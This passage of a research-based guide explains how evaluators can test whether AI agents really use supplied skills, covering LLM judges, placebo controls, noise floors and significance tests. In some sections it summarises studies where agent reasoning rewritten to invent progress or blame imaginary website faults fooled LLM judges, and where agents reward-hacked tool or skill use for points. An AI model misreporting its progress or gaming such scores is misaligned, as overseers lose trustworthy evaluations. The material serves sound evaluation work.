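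The 34% base rate doesn't match the paper's other results. On average, the correct skill changed 29% of the twelve models' answers, and none of the other skill conditions averaged more than 30%. The agents also claimed the correct skill in 99% of runs in the main results, compared with 95% here. Hu and colleagues don't explain either difference.

Unreadable replies may be the cause. The main results exclude them from the reliance rate, but the detector test may have included them, since its 3,600 runs are the full number for twelve models and 300 problems. If the test counted unreadable answers as changed and unreadable attributions as no claim, the base rate would rise and the claim rate would fall. Some of the changes the detectors "missed" would then be formatting failures.

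### Predicting a flip or recognising a procedure

The detectors failed to predict changed answers, but they may still have recognised when an agent was following a skill. For nine of the twelve models, an irrelevant skill changed answers about as often as the correct one, and for one other model it changed them clearly more often, so many of the changes were probably noise. No detector could predict those changes from the trace, because they depend partly on chance in a separate run without the skill, which the detector isn't given.

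Suppose an agent follows Forward Chaining in 80 of 100 runs, and 34 answers flip for unrelated reasons. A judge that recognises all 80 runs will flag about 27 of the 34 flips. Measured against the flips, its precision will be 34% and its recall 80%, the same as if it had flagged 80 runs at random. The published figures therefore can't show whether a judge reads traces well or is guessing.

GPT-5-mini is an extreme case because the correct skill changed only about 1% of its answers. If it followed the skill in all 300 runs and a judge correctly said so each time, the judge's precision would still be about 1%.

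How often a skill changes the answer also depends on how often the model fails without it, which may not be visible in a trace. The correct skill changed 56% of the two GPT-5.4 models' answers, so flagging every run by these models without reading the traces would have a precision of about 56%, far higher than that of any of the four detectors.

Testing whether a judge can recognise a procedure requires knowing which runs followed it. The logic problems would suit this test because a program could check whether each written step applies a rule in the permitted direction. Hu and colleagues scored their detectors only against changed answers.

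A single trace can be enough when the evaluator already knows how the model performs without help. METR's detector recognised nearly all the runs that used a clue, but METR had deliberately chosen problems that the models had repeatedly failed without one.

### Labels for how an answer treats a skill

Cho and Park used GPT-5.5 as a judge to look for signs that agents had followed the skills they fetched. They gave it the programming task, the agent's search query, excerpts from the skills returned and the final answer, and had it assign one of five labels: appropriate use, misuse, no visible use, formatting failure or unclear. They didn't show it the answer from the matched run without skills or tell it whether either answer was correct, so it couldn't infer use from a changed result.

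The judge labelled 429 runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. It found no visible use of the skill in 64.4% of DeepSeek's 45 harmful flips and 72.5% of Gemini's 40. Cho and Park take this as evidence that agents often fetch a skill but then fail to use it in their answer. But the judge also found no visible use in nine of the 13 helpful flips. The experiment used a temperature of 0.7, which made the models' outputs partly random, so some flips in both directions were probably due to chance.

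Cho and Park also sorted all 429 runs into three broader groups. Their counts show how often the result changed in each:

| Judge's verdict | DeepSeek runs | DeepSeek results changed | Gemini runs | Gemini results changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate use | 89 | 11% | 26 | 15% |
| No clear use | 129 | 27% | 152 | 24% |
| Problematic use | 15 | 53% | 18 | 28% |

Results changed least often in runs the judge labelled "appropriate use". Agents may have mostly applied the skills well on tasks they could already solve. The judge may also have recognised bad code without being told it was wrong, and labelled it misuse. Either way, an evaluator who treated "appropriate use" as a sign that the result depended on the skill would mostly pick the wrong runs.

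A human audit suggests that GPT-5.5's labels are only roughly reliable. Nine people who hadn't worked on the paper labelled 50 of the 85 harmful flips, giving 150 labels. A majority agreed on one of the five labels in 42 cases, and GPT-5.5 had chosen the same label in 22 of them (52%). On the simpler question of whether the answer engaged with the skill at all, the people agreed 84% of the time, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority in 41 of 49 cases.

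Much of the 84% agreement could be due to chance, because most of the labels were "not engaged". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.40. With 84% agreement, that alpha implies that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement. The annotators also knew from the instructions that every answer they were reading had failed, which may have made them reluctant to call any use appropriate.

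The audit doesn't show how often the judge reports skill use when the agent had no skill. Many of the skills taught standard techniques, such as counting items with a hash map, so an agent can write an answer that matches a skill it never read. An evaluator could measure this false-alarm rate by giving the judge the skill's text with answers from the runs without skills, and counting how often it labels them "appropriate use".

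### Rewriting the reasoning to change the verdict

False statements in a trace can also mislead judges. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this with judges assessing whether a web agent had completed its task, not whether it had used a skill.

The experiment used 800 recorded runs on 659 web tasks, such as booking a hotel or finding a product. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning at each step, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine judge models then assessed whether each run had succeeded. In one run, the user wanted a hot spring package from 30 March, but the agent clicked 31 March. Given the original reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the mistake and failed the run. It passed the run after Claude rewrote the reasoning to say that the system had confirmed 30 March.

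The rewrites followed five strategies. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident or careful and reflective. The other three made misleading claims by inventing progress, blaming imaginary faults in the website, or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to satisfy it.

Inventing progress misled judges most, raising the false positive rate (the share of failed runs that a judge passes) by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A confident tone typically added 5 to 10 points, and a show of careful reflection had less effect. Some judges were harder to fool, but blaming the website still raised the rate by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for o4-mini.

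The paper's headline figure, a rise of "up to 90%", is a relative increase. GPT-4o wrongly passed 29% of the failed runs with their original reasoning and about 56% with invented progress, a rise of 27 points, or 94%. The largest reported relative increase was 117%, for o4-mini, but that judge started from a rate of only 6%.

The remedies helped only partly. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from about 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral-12B, the effect fell only from 36 points to 32. Giving the judge a list of requirements to check helped less consistently. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts, or letting the judge reason for longer, also reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

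Some of these remedies made judges miss real successes. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. The judges seem to need the reasoning to interpret the actions, so hiding it removes useful information along with false claims.

The judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be harder to fool. The labels for real successes are also less certain than those for failures. GPT-5 labelled 500 of the runs after agreeing with one person on all 50 tasks in a check, but the scores of two other models in that check imply that at most four of the 50 runs were successes. The false positive rates depend on the failures, which the check covered much better.

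A judge of skill use would probably be at least as easy to mislead as the judges in *Gaming the Judge*, though the paper doesn't test this. If an agent falsely claims to have chosen 30 March, a screenshot can disprove it. If an agent writes "following invoice-tax", the action log can show whether it opened the skill file, and the arithmetic can show whether it rounded each line. But nothing in that one run can disprove a claim that the skill changed the total.

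### When a score rewards apparent use

An evaluation can encourage agents to appear to use skills even if nobody intends that. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1 point for a correct invoice and 0.2 points for naming a skill. An agent that gets 90% of invoices right and never names a skill averages 0.90. Another gets 80% right but starts every reply with "Following invoice-tax", so it averages 1.00. If the firm picks the agent with the higher score, it gets the less accurate one. Points for opening SKILL.md, or for a narrative that convinces a judge, could have the same effect.

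The risk is greater if the firm trains an agent on the score, because training can strengthen whatever behaviour earns points. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model for scientific image problems that originally got full marks for tool use when it called no tools, so it learned never to call any. Its developers then added a bonus for calling at least one tool, and the model stopped avoiding tools. The model gets the bonus whether or not the tool's result contributes to the answer.

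*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, "tool-call hacking", in research agents that search the web and other sources. An agent earns its reward with properly formatted calls and correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. As evidence, the paper shows that an agent called DeepResearcher relied on fewer and fewer of its tools as training went on. This is weak evidence, since the agent may have learned which tools worked best. A stronger test, which also follows from the paper's definition, is to change what a tool returns and check whether the reasoning or the answer changes.

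The closest evidence for skills is about how often agents call them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Skip?*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide when a skill was worth calling in simulated household tasks. Without skills, the model solved 78.9% of the tasks. Four versions with skills did as follows:

| Version | Skill calls per task | Calls that worked | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills added, no training in when to call them | 2.55 | 70.9% | 75.8% |
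| Trained only on comparisons at individual skill calls | 4.29 | 41.7% | 80.5% |
| Full method, one round | 0.66 | 94.1% | 82.8% |
| Full method, three rounds | 0.44 | 100.0% | 86.7% |

The full method compared successful attempts at a whole task with failed ones, and calling a skill with skipping it at the same point in a run. The version that called skills most often had the most trouble calling them correctly, and the version that called them least solved the most tasks. Scoring agents by their number of skill calls would have ranked these two in the wrong order. However, training didn't reward any version for the number of calls, so the results don't show an agent exploiting such a score.

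Chen and colleagues also compared 513 pairs of runs, each with one run that had access to skills and one that didn't. Access improved the outcome in 13.5% of pairs, worsened it in 8.4% and had no clear effect in the other 78.2%. If individual calls follow a similar pattern, most of the points awarded for calling a skill would go to calls that made no clear difference.

Some training systems treat skill calls as a record of use. In *SkillForge* (2026), the agent writes a tag with the name of each skill it calls, and the system uses these tags to track how effective each skill is. The tag is good evidence that the agent called the skill, but it doesn't show that the agent followed the skill's instructions.

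No published experiment seems to have shown directly that an agent learned to cite, load or narrate skills because a score rewarded it. The concern that one might is inferred from the tool experiments and from reward exploitation more generally. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each component added to a reward gives a model something new to exploit. It also describes models that learn to imitate the wording of rigorous reasoning without doing the reasoning.

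One way to avoid this is to reward only the result. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives an agent 1 point for completing the task and nothing for correctly formatted tool calls, partly to stop it from exploiting the format. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) also rewards only the result when training a model to search for skills. It gives no bonus for finding the intended skill, because labels identifying that skill are hard to collect and another skill may work too. This removes any reward for merely appearing to use a skill, but it doesn't penalize an agent for making a pointless call if its answer is correct.

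Ma and colleagues try to reward dependence on the evidence. After each search, their agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite them. One reward only checks that the citations are valid and consistent with that verdict, so an agent could earn it by citing any real result. A second reward is harder to exploit. The training system damages the evidence that the agent called helpful, then rewards the agent if it becomes less likely to call the damaged version helpful. But this reward tests the agent's verdict on the evidence rather than its answer, so an agent could learn to reject damaged evidence and still answer from memory.

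## A test procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who can't rely on one trace has to run an experiment. The procedure below has eight steps. "Published" means at least one experiment on skills has used the step. "Inference" means the step follows from published results but doesn't come from an existing protocol for skills.

1. State which claim about "use" the test has to support. (Inference)
2. Fix the model, harness, prompts and budgets, and choose tasks that the agent neither always solves nor always fails. (Published)
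3. Run each task several times with the skill, without it and with a placebo skill. (Published)
4. Measure how often two no-skill runs give different answers. (Inference, though evaluators of other changes to models do this)
5. Add a harmless step to the skill that the agent wouldn't take unprompted. (Inference)
6. Look for that step in the action log. (Inference)
7. Ask the agent which skill it used only after it has committed its answer. (Published)
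8. Report helpful and harmful flips, costs and missing data. (Published)

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Few evaluators need all eight steps, because the weaker claims need much less evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The skill was available | The harness configuration for that run |
| The agent loaded it | A log entry showing that the full text entered the context |
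| The agent mentioned it | The trace or the attribution |
| The agent followed one of its steps in a given run | That step in the run's log, if it almost never appears in no-skill runs |
| Having the skill changes answers | Repeated runs in which answers differ more between the two conditions than within them |
| The skill's content changes answers | The same result against a placebo skill |
| The skill helps | More helpful flips than harmful ones, by a margin that chance would rarely produce |
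| The skill makes no practical difference | An interval for its effect that lies wholly within limits chosen in advance |
| One past success depended on it | Repeated runs of that task that almost always fail without it and usually succeed with it |
| The agent reports its use accurately | Attributions from runs with the skill and with a placebo, checked against the relevant result above |

A maintainer who wants to retire a skill needs evidence that it makes no practical difference. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore sets in advance the largest difference that counts as none. The choice of threshold matters. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, for example, the interval for the real skills' advantage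 over the control ran from −2.2 to +3.4 points, which rules out a difference of 5 points but not one of 3.

### Fixing the system and choosing tasks

Dong and colleagues hold constant the model version, sampling settings, tools, prompts, directory layout, and limits on tokens, time and agent steps. They start each run in a fresh environment and turn off the agent's memory for the main comparisons.

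For the no-skill run, the evaluator should uninstall the skill. *Agent Skills Matter* used a weaker control that left the skill installed and told the agent that opening any skill would fail the experiment. With that control, the agent may still see the skill's description, and the warning may change how the agent works. Alternating runs with and without the skill also helps, so that a change at the model provider doesn't affect only one condition.

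In their audit of action logs, Zhou and colleagues recommend tasks that the agent passes 50% to 90% of the time without the skill, because there is little room for improvement above 90%. But a strict 50% minimum would exclude some of the most informative tasks, such as the SkillsBench flood task, which agents almost never passed without the skill. A task that the agent always fails without the skill is worth keeping if the skill addresses the cause of the failure.

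The runs used to choose the tasks shouldn't also serve as the baseline. Suppose an agent passes each task half the time, and the evaluator keeps only the tasks it failed in a trial run. The agent will pass about half of them on the next attempt, even without a skill.

### Three conditions

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, published a design that includes a placebo. They tested 31 public web-development skills on 50 projects, using 117 pairings in which the skill matched the project's technology. The placebo was a real skill for an unrelated technology, within 5% of the original's length. They ran each condition three times and measured the percentage of tasks that the agent passed within two attempts. The table shows the differences in percentage points:

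| Model | Skill minus no skill | Placebo minus no skill | Skill minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The placebo hurt Qwen more than the real skills did, so the added text is a more likely cause of its loss than bad advice. Without the placebo, an evaluator might have blamed the advice. GPT-5.1 shows the opposite pattern, but its total loss may be due to chance, since the 95% interval (−3.4 to +0.5) includes zero.

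The evaluator should test the model that will use the skill. In this experiment, a skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.12. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because three runs give only a rough estimate for each pairing.

### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the evaluator runs every task at least twice without the skill. The evaluator then compares the answers from these runs with each other, using the same method as for comparing answers with and without the skill.

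*WatchPoint* (2026), which tests coding agents on web projects, includes such a comparison by accident. One of its conditions adds a simulated user who speaks only after the agent's first attempt has failed, so first attempts should have the same results with and without this user. But at temperature 0, the first attempt's result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another. An evaluator who added a useless skill to one set of runs could see just as many changes.

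Individual results can vary between runs even when the average score is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent's overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. But it passed 15 scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-run scores on 500 software tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten identical runs, depending on the setup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that range applies everywhere and recommends measuring the variation in one's own setup. Lowering the temperature does not replace this measurement, because variation persisted at temperature 0 in both experiments. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of evaluation, also advises against changing the temperature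 to reduce variance.

### A worked example with 200 invoices

Suppose a firm tests whether the content of invoice-tax changes the totals on its invoices. It runs 200 invoices with the skill, with a placebo skill of the same length, and twice without any skill. The three comparisons give these invented results:

| Runs compared | Totals that differ | Rate | Excess of the skill's 24% over this rate | 95% interval for the excess |
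|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and no skill | 48 | 24% | | |
| Placebo and no skill | 34 | 17% | 7 points | −0.9 to 14.9 |
| No skill and no skill | 30 | 15% | 9 points | 1.3 to 16.7 |

For two rates *a* and *b*, each from *n* invoices, the interval is

(*a* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*]

With *a* = 0.24, *b* = 0.15 and *n* = 200, the square root is 0.039 and the margin is 7.7 points.

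This calculation assumes that the invoices are a random sample of those the firm cares about, and that their totals change independently of one another. It also treats the two rates as if they came from different invoices, although both come from the same ones. The totals of harder invoices will tend to change in both comparisons, so the true interval is probably narrower.

The firm can correct for this by counting the invoices that changed in only one comparison. Suppose that 14 invoices changed with both the skill and the placebo. Then 34 changed only with the skill and 20 only with the placebo. The excess is still 7 points, but its interval becomes −0.1 to 14.1, using

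standard error = √[34 + 20 − (34 − 20)²/200] / 200 = 0.036

Either way, the result is evidence that having the skill changes totals, since the excess over the noise floor is unlikely to be zero. It doesn't establish that the skill's content causes the change, because the excess over the placebo could still be due to chance.

So 200 invoices are not enough for the firm's question. If the true excess over the placebo is 7 points, a test of this size will detect it only about 41% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the simple formula gives

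*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.24 × 0.76 + 0.17 × 0.83] / 0.07² ≈ 520

By the same calculation, detecting the 9-point excess over the noise floor would take about 300 invoices, and detecting the 2-point difference between the placebo and the noise floor would take about 5,300.

More runs per invoice also help, but less than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs share runs. Five runs with the skill and five without give 25 mixed pairs and ten no-skill pairs per invoice. The firm should average each kind of pair within each invoice, then estimate the interval by resampling whole invoices, a method called the bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws 200 invoices at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the excess each time. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

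Dong and colleagues use 10,000 such draws over tasks. But their benchmark has only four tasks, which can produce just 35 different combinations, so the intervals will be crude.

### When a useful skill lowers the flip rate

Subtracting the noise floor can hide a skill's effect when the skill makes an agent more consistent. Suppose an agent gets a task right 80% of the time without the skill and 100% of the time with it. Two runs without the skill will differ in correctness 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), while a run with the skill and one without will differ only 20% of the time. The excess over the noise floor is −12 points, although the skill improves accuracy.

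The evaluator can correct this by also measuring how often runs with the skill disagree with each other, and using the average of the two disagreement rates as the baseline. Here, runs with the skill never disagree, so the baseline is (32% + 0%) / 2 = 16% and the excess is 4 points. If the agent is right with probability *p* without the skill and *q* with it, and the runs are independent, the corrected excess equals (*q* − *p*)². It is zero only when the skill doesn't change the chance of a right answer. This needs no extra runs if the evaluator has already repeated both conditions.

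To report the size of the effect, the evaluator should give the change in accuracy. The corrected excess does not measure the share of answers that the skill changed, because it quadruples from 4 to 16 points when the difference between *q* and *p* doubles from 20 to 40 points.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test shows whether helpful flips outnumber harmful ones by more than chance would explain. If a skill has no effect, a change from wrong to right is as likely as a change from right to wrong, like heads and tails. Tasks with the same result in both runs drop out. If there are *m* flips in all and *c* in the rarer direction, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

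*p* = 2 × (number of ways to get *c* or fewer heads in *m* tosses) / 2^*m*

with a maximum of 1. In one of Cho and Park's comparisons, a model had one helpful flip and nine harmful ones. There is one way to toss no heads in ten tosses and ten ways to toss one head, so *p* = 2 × 11 / 1,024, or about 0.02.

An evaluator needs at least six flips to reach the usual 5% threshold, however many tasks there were. Five flips in the same direction give *p* = 0.06, and six give 0.03.

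In the invoice example, suppose that 28 of the 48 changed totals went from wrong to right, 12 from right to wrong and 8 from one wrong total to another. The test compares the 28 with the 12 and gives *p* = 0.017. Accuracy rose by 8 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 14.1. Helpful and harmful flips can cancel out in the accuracy change, so the evaluator should also report the flip rate.

To find out whether the skill's content helped, the evaluator can apply the test to the skill and placebo runs. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* did this and found that 26 results were better with the real skills and 23 were better with the control (*p* = 0.775).

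The test takes one pair of results per task. Entering five runs of one task as five separate tasks would make the evidence look stronger than it is. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, cites work showing that error estimates that account for repeated runs can be more than three times as large as those that don't. An evaluator can use the majority result for each task, or resample whole tasks as above.

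### Probabilities and past runs

Repeated runs can show how likely an agent is to succeed with and without a skill, but they rarely show whether a particular past success depended on the skill.

Suppose the agent gets a certain invoice right in 90% of runs with invoice-tax and 60% of runs without it. As with average pass rates on a benchmark, these two rates limit how many of the successes with the skill needed it, but they don't settle whether a particular run would have failed without it. Out of every 90 successes with the skill, at least 30 needed it. At most 40 did, because only 40 of every 100 runs would have failed without the skill.

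The chance that Tuesday's total depended on the skill is therefore between 33% (30/90) and 44% (40/90). More runs would make the 90% and 60% more precise but would never narrow this range to a single number, because nobody can repeat Tuesday's run with the same chance events and only the skill removed.

The range is most useful when the agent almost never succeeds without the skill, as on the flood task, but showing that success is this rare takes many runs. If the agent fails all ten of ten no-skill runs, its true success rate without the skill could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A hundred failures in a hundred runs would lower that limit to about 3%.

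### Adding a distinctive step

It is often easier to tell whether an agent followed an instruction in one past run, if the instruction leaves a mark that would be very unlikely to appear otherwise. An evaluator can add such an instruction. For invoice-tax, it might read: "After rounding, save the tax on each line to a file named tax-K7.txt, starting with the last line."

A good step of this kind has four properties:

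- It does no harm and doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.
- It leaves evidence in the action log or the working directory, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on what the agent wrote about it.
- The agent couldn't guess it from the skill's name, its description or the task.
- It records part of the procedure under test.

On the invoice for €10, €20 and €30, where comparing totals reveals nothing, the file should contain 6.00, 4.00 and 2.00. A file with these amounts shows that the agent read the instruction and acted on it. If the amounts are unrounded, the agent followed the new step but not the rounding rule.

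The evaluator should first check that the step doesn't appear in no-skill runs. Putting a different code in each version of the skill, including the placebo, also shows which version the agent read. If the agent creates the placebo's file much less often than the real skill's, it may be paying less attention to the placebo, which would make the comparison less fair.

*SkillCenter* (2026) takes a related approach, with some tasks that depend on conventions documented only in the supplied skill. The right skill was decisive only where the agent lacked the knowledge. Unlike those conventions, a distinctive step doesn't affect the answer, so evaluators can use it to detect that an agent followed a skill it didn't need.

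The added step can change the agent's behavior. Writing down the tax on each line may make the agent round by line, or help it notice a mistake. So the evaluator also has to run the original skill and check that accuracy is similar. An agent may also skip an odd instruction because it looks pointless or suspicious, so a missing file doesn't show that the agent ignored the rest of the skill.

### Attribution, costs and missing data

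Hu and colleagues also asked the agent their attribution question after runs without a skill. The evaluator should ask it after placebo runs as well. If the agent credits the placebo as often as the real skill, its answers are not evidence that it used either one.

Evaluators should report cost alongside accuracy. Yang and Fan found that skills raised token use by 72% to 91% for three models and by 394% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's increase was larger partly because its runs without skills often failed early and so used few tokens. Dong and colleagues report the cost per successful run, which is the total cost divided by the number of passes. For example, an agent that costs $1.00 per run and passes half its tasks costs $2.00 per success. If a skill raises the cost to $1.50 per run and the pass rate to 90%, each success costs $1.67.

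Missing answers can affect the flip rate as much as chance does. Suppose ten of the 200 invoice pairs contained an unreadable total, and the totals differed in 48 of the other 190. The flip rate could be anywhere from 24% (48/200) to 29% (58/200). The evaluator should report how many answers were missing in each condition.

Dong and colleagues rerun or flag runs that fail because of a network fault or similar problem, and don't count them against the model. Evaluators have to fix this rule in advance and apply it the same way to every condition. If a long skill makes runs time out more often, rerunning them without reporting it would hide that effect.

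### Long tasks

Two agents that spend hours on a market report will almost never produce the same file. If any difference counts as a change, every pair of runs differs and the noise floor is 100%.

One solution is to compare partial-credit scores instead. These vary less than pass or fail results because a nearly correct run might earn 0.7 instead of failing. In one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, the agent identifies a crystal from X-ray data. Half of the score depends on how accurately the agent measures the crystal's dimensions and half on how well its model fits the data, but the agent scores zero if it names the wrong crystal structure.

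Partial credit doesn't remove all the variation between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long office tasks, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. To address such variation, *Identical Runs, Different Results* studied a single coding task, running each combination of agent and model 52 times and scoring the finished product on a continuous scale.

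The evaluator can also compare intermediate steps, such as whether the agent checked its sources or ran a test before editing. It is best to choose these features before reading any logs and to measure a noise floor for each. Someone who tests 20 features at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm if the skill has no effect.

If the harness can save its state, evaluators can also pause a run just before the skill becomes relevant and restart it from there several times, with and without the skill. This suggestion is an inference, not a published protocol for skills. Restarting from a saved state removes variation from the earlier work and uses less compute than repeating the whole task, but it measures the skill's effect only from that point on.

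### A cheaper version

Running 200 tasks five times in each of three conditions takes 3,000 runs, which many teams can't afford. Shah, in *How to Evaluate Agent Skills (And Why You Should)*, a post on the blog of the agent developer OpenHands, describes a much smaller test. It needs a task that the agent can finish in one run, a program that marks the result, and runs with and without the skill. Shah tried three tasks, with ten runs per condition spread over five models:

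| Task | Passed without the skill | Passed with the skill | Average time without | Average time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List serious software vulnerabilities | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 266 s | 109 s |
| Extract figures from financial reports | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 87 s | 99 s |
| Combine a spreadsheet and a PDF | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | not given | not given |

Only the vulnerability result is convincing. However one pairs those runs, there are ten helpful flips and no harmful ones, so *p* = 0.002. Shah calls the skill for financial reports a safety net that improves consistency, based on a single extra success that could easily be chance. The same goes for the spreadsheet task.

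A team could extend this test with a few small additions. It could choose ten tasks on which following the skill should produce a particular answer that the agent wouldn't normally give, such as invoices where rounding by line changes the total. Running each task three times with the skill and three times without it takes 60 runs. The runs without the skill give a rough estimate of how much the results vary by chance. Adding a distinctive step to the skill shows whether the agent followed it, provided the team also checks a few runs without the step. Asking an attribution question adds only one message to each run.

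Evaluators who want to know whether the skill's advice is responsible for an improvement need to add 30 placebo runs. A maintainer deciding whether to keep a skill can leave them out, because nobody would install the placebo. If there is money for only one extra run per task, a second no-skill run is usually the better choice, because without it the team can't tell how many changes are due to chance.

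Ten tasks are enough to detect only large effects. With one majority result per task, at least six of the ten results must flip, all in the same direction, for McNemar's test to reach the 5% level.
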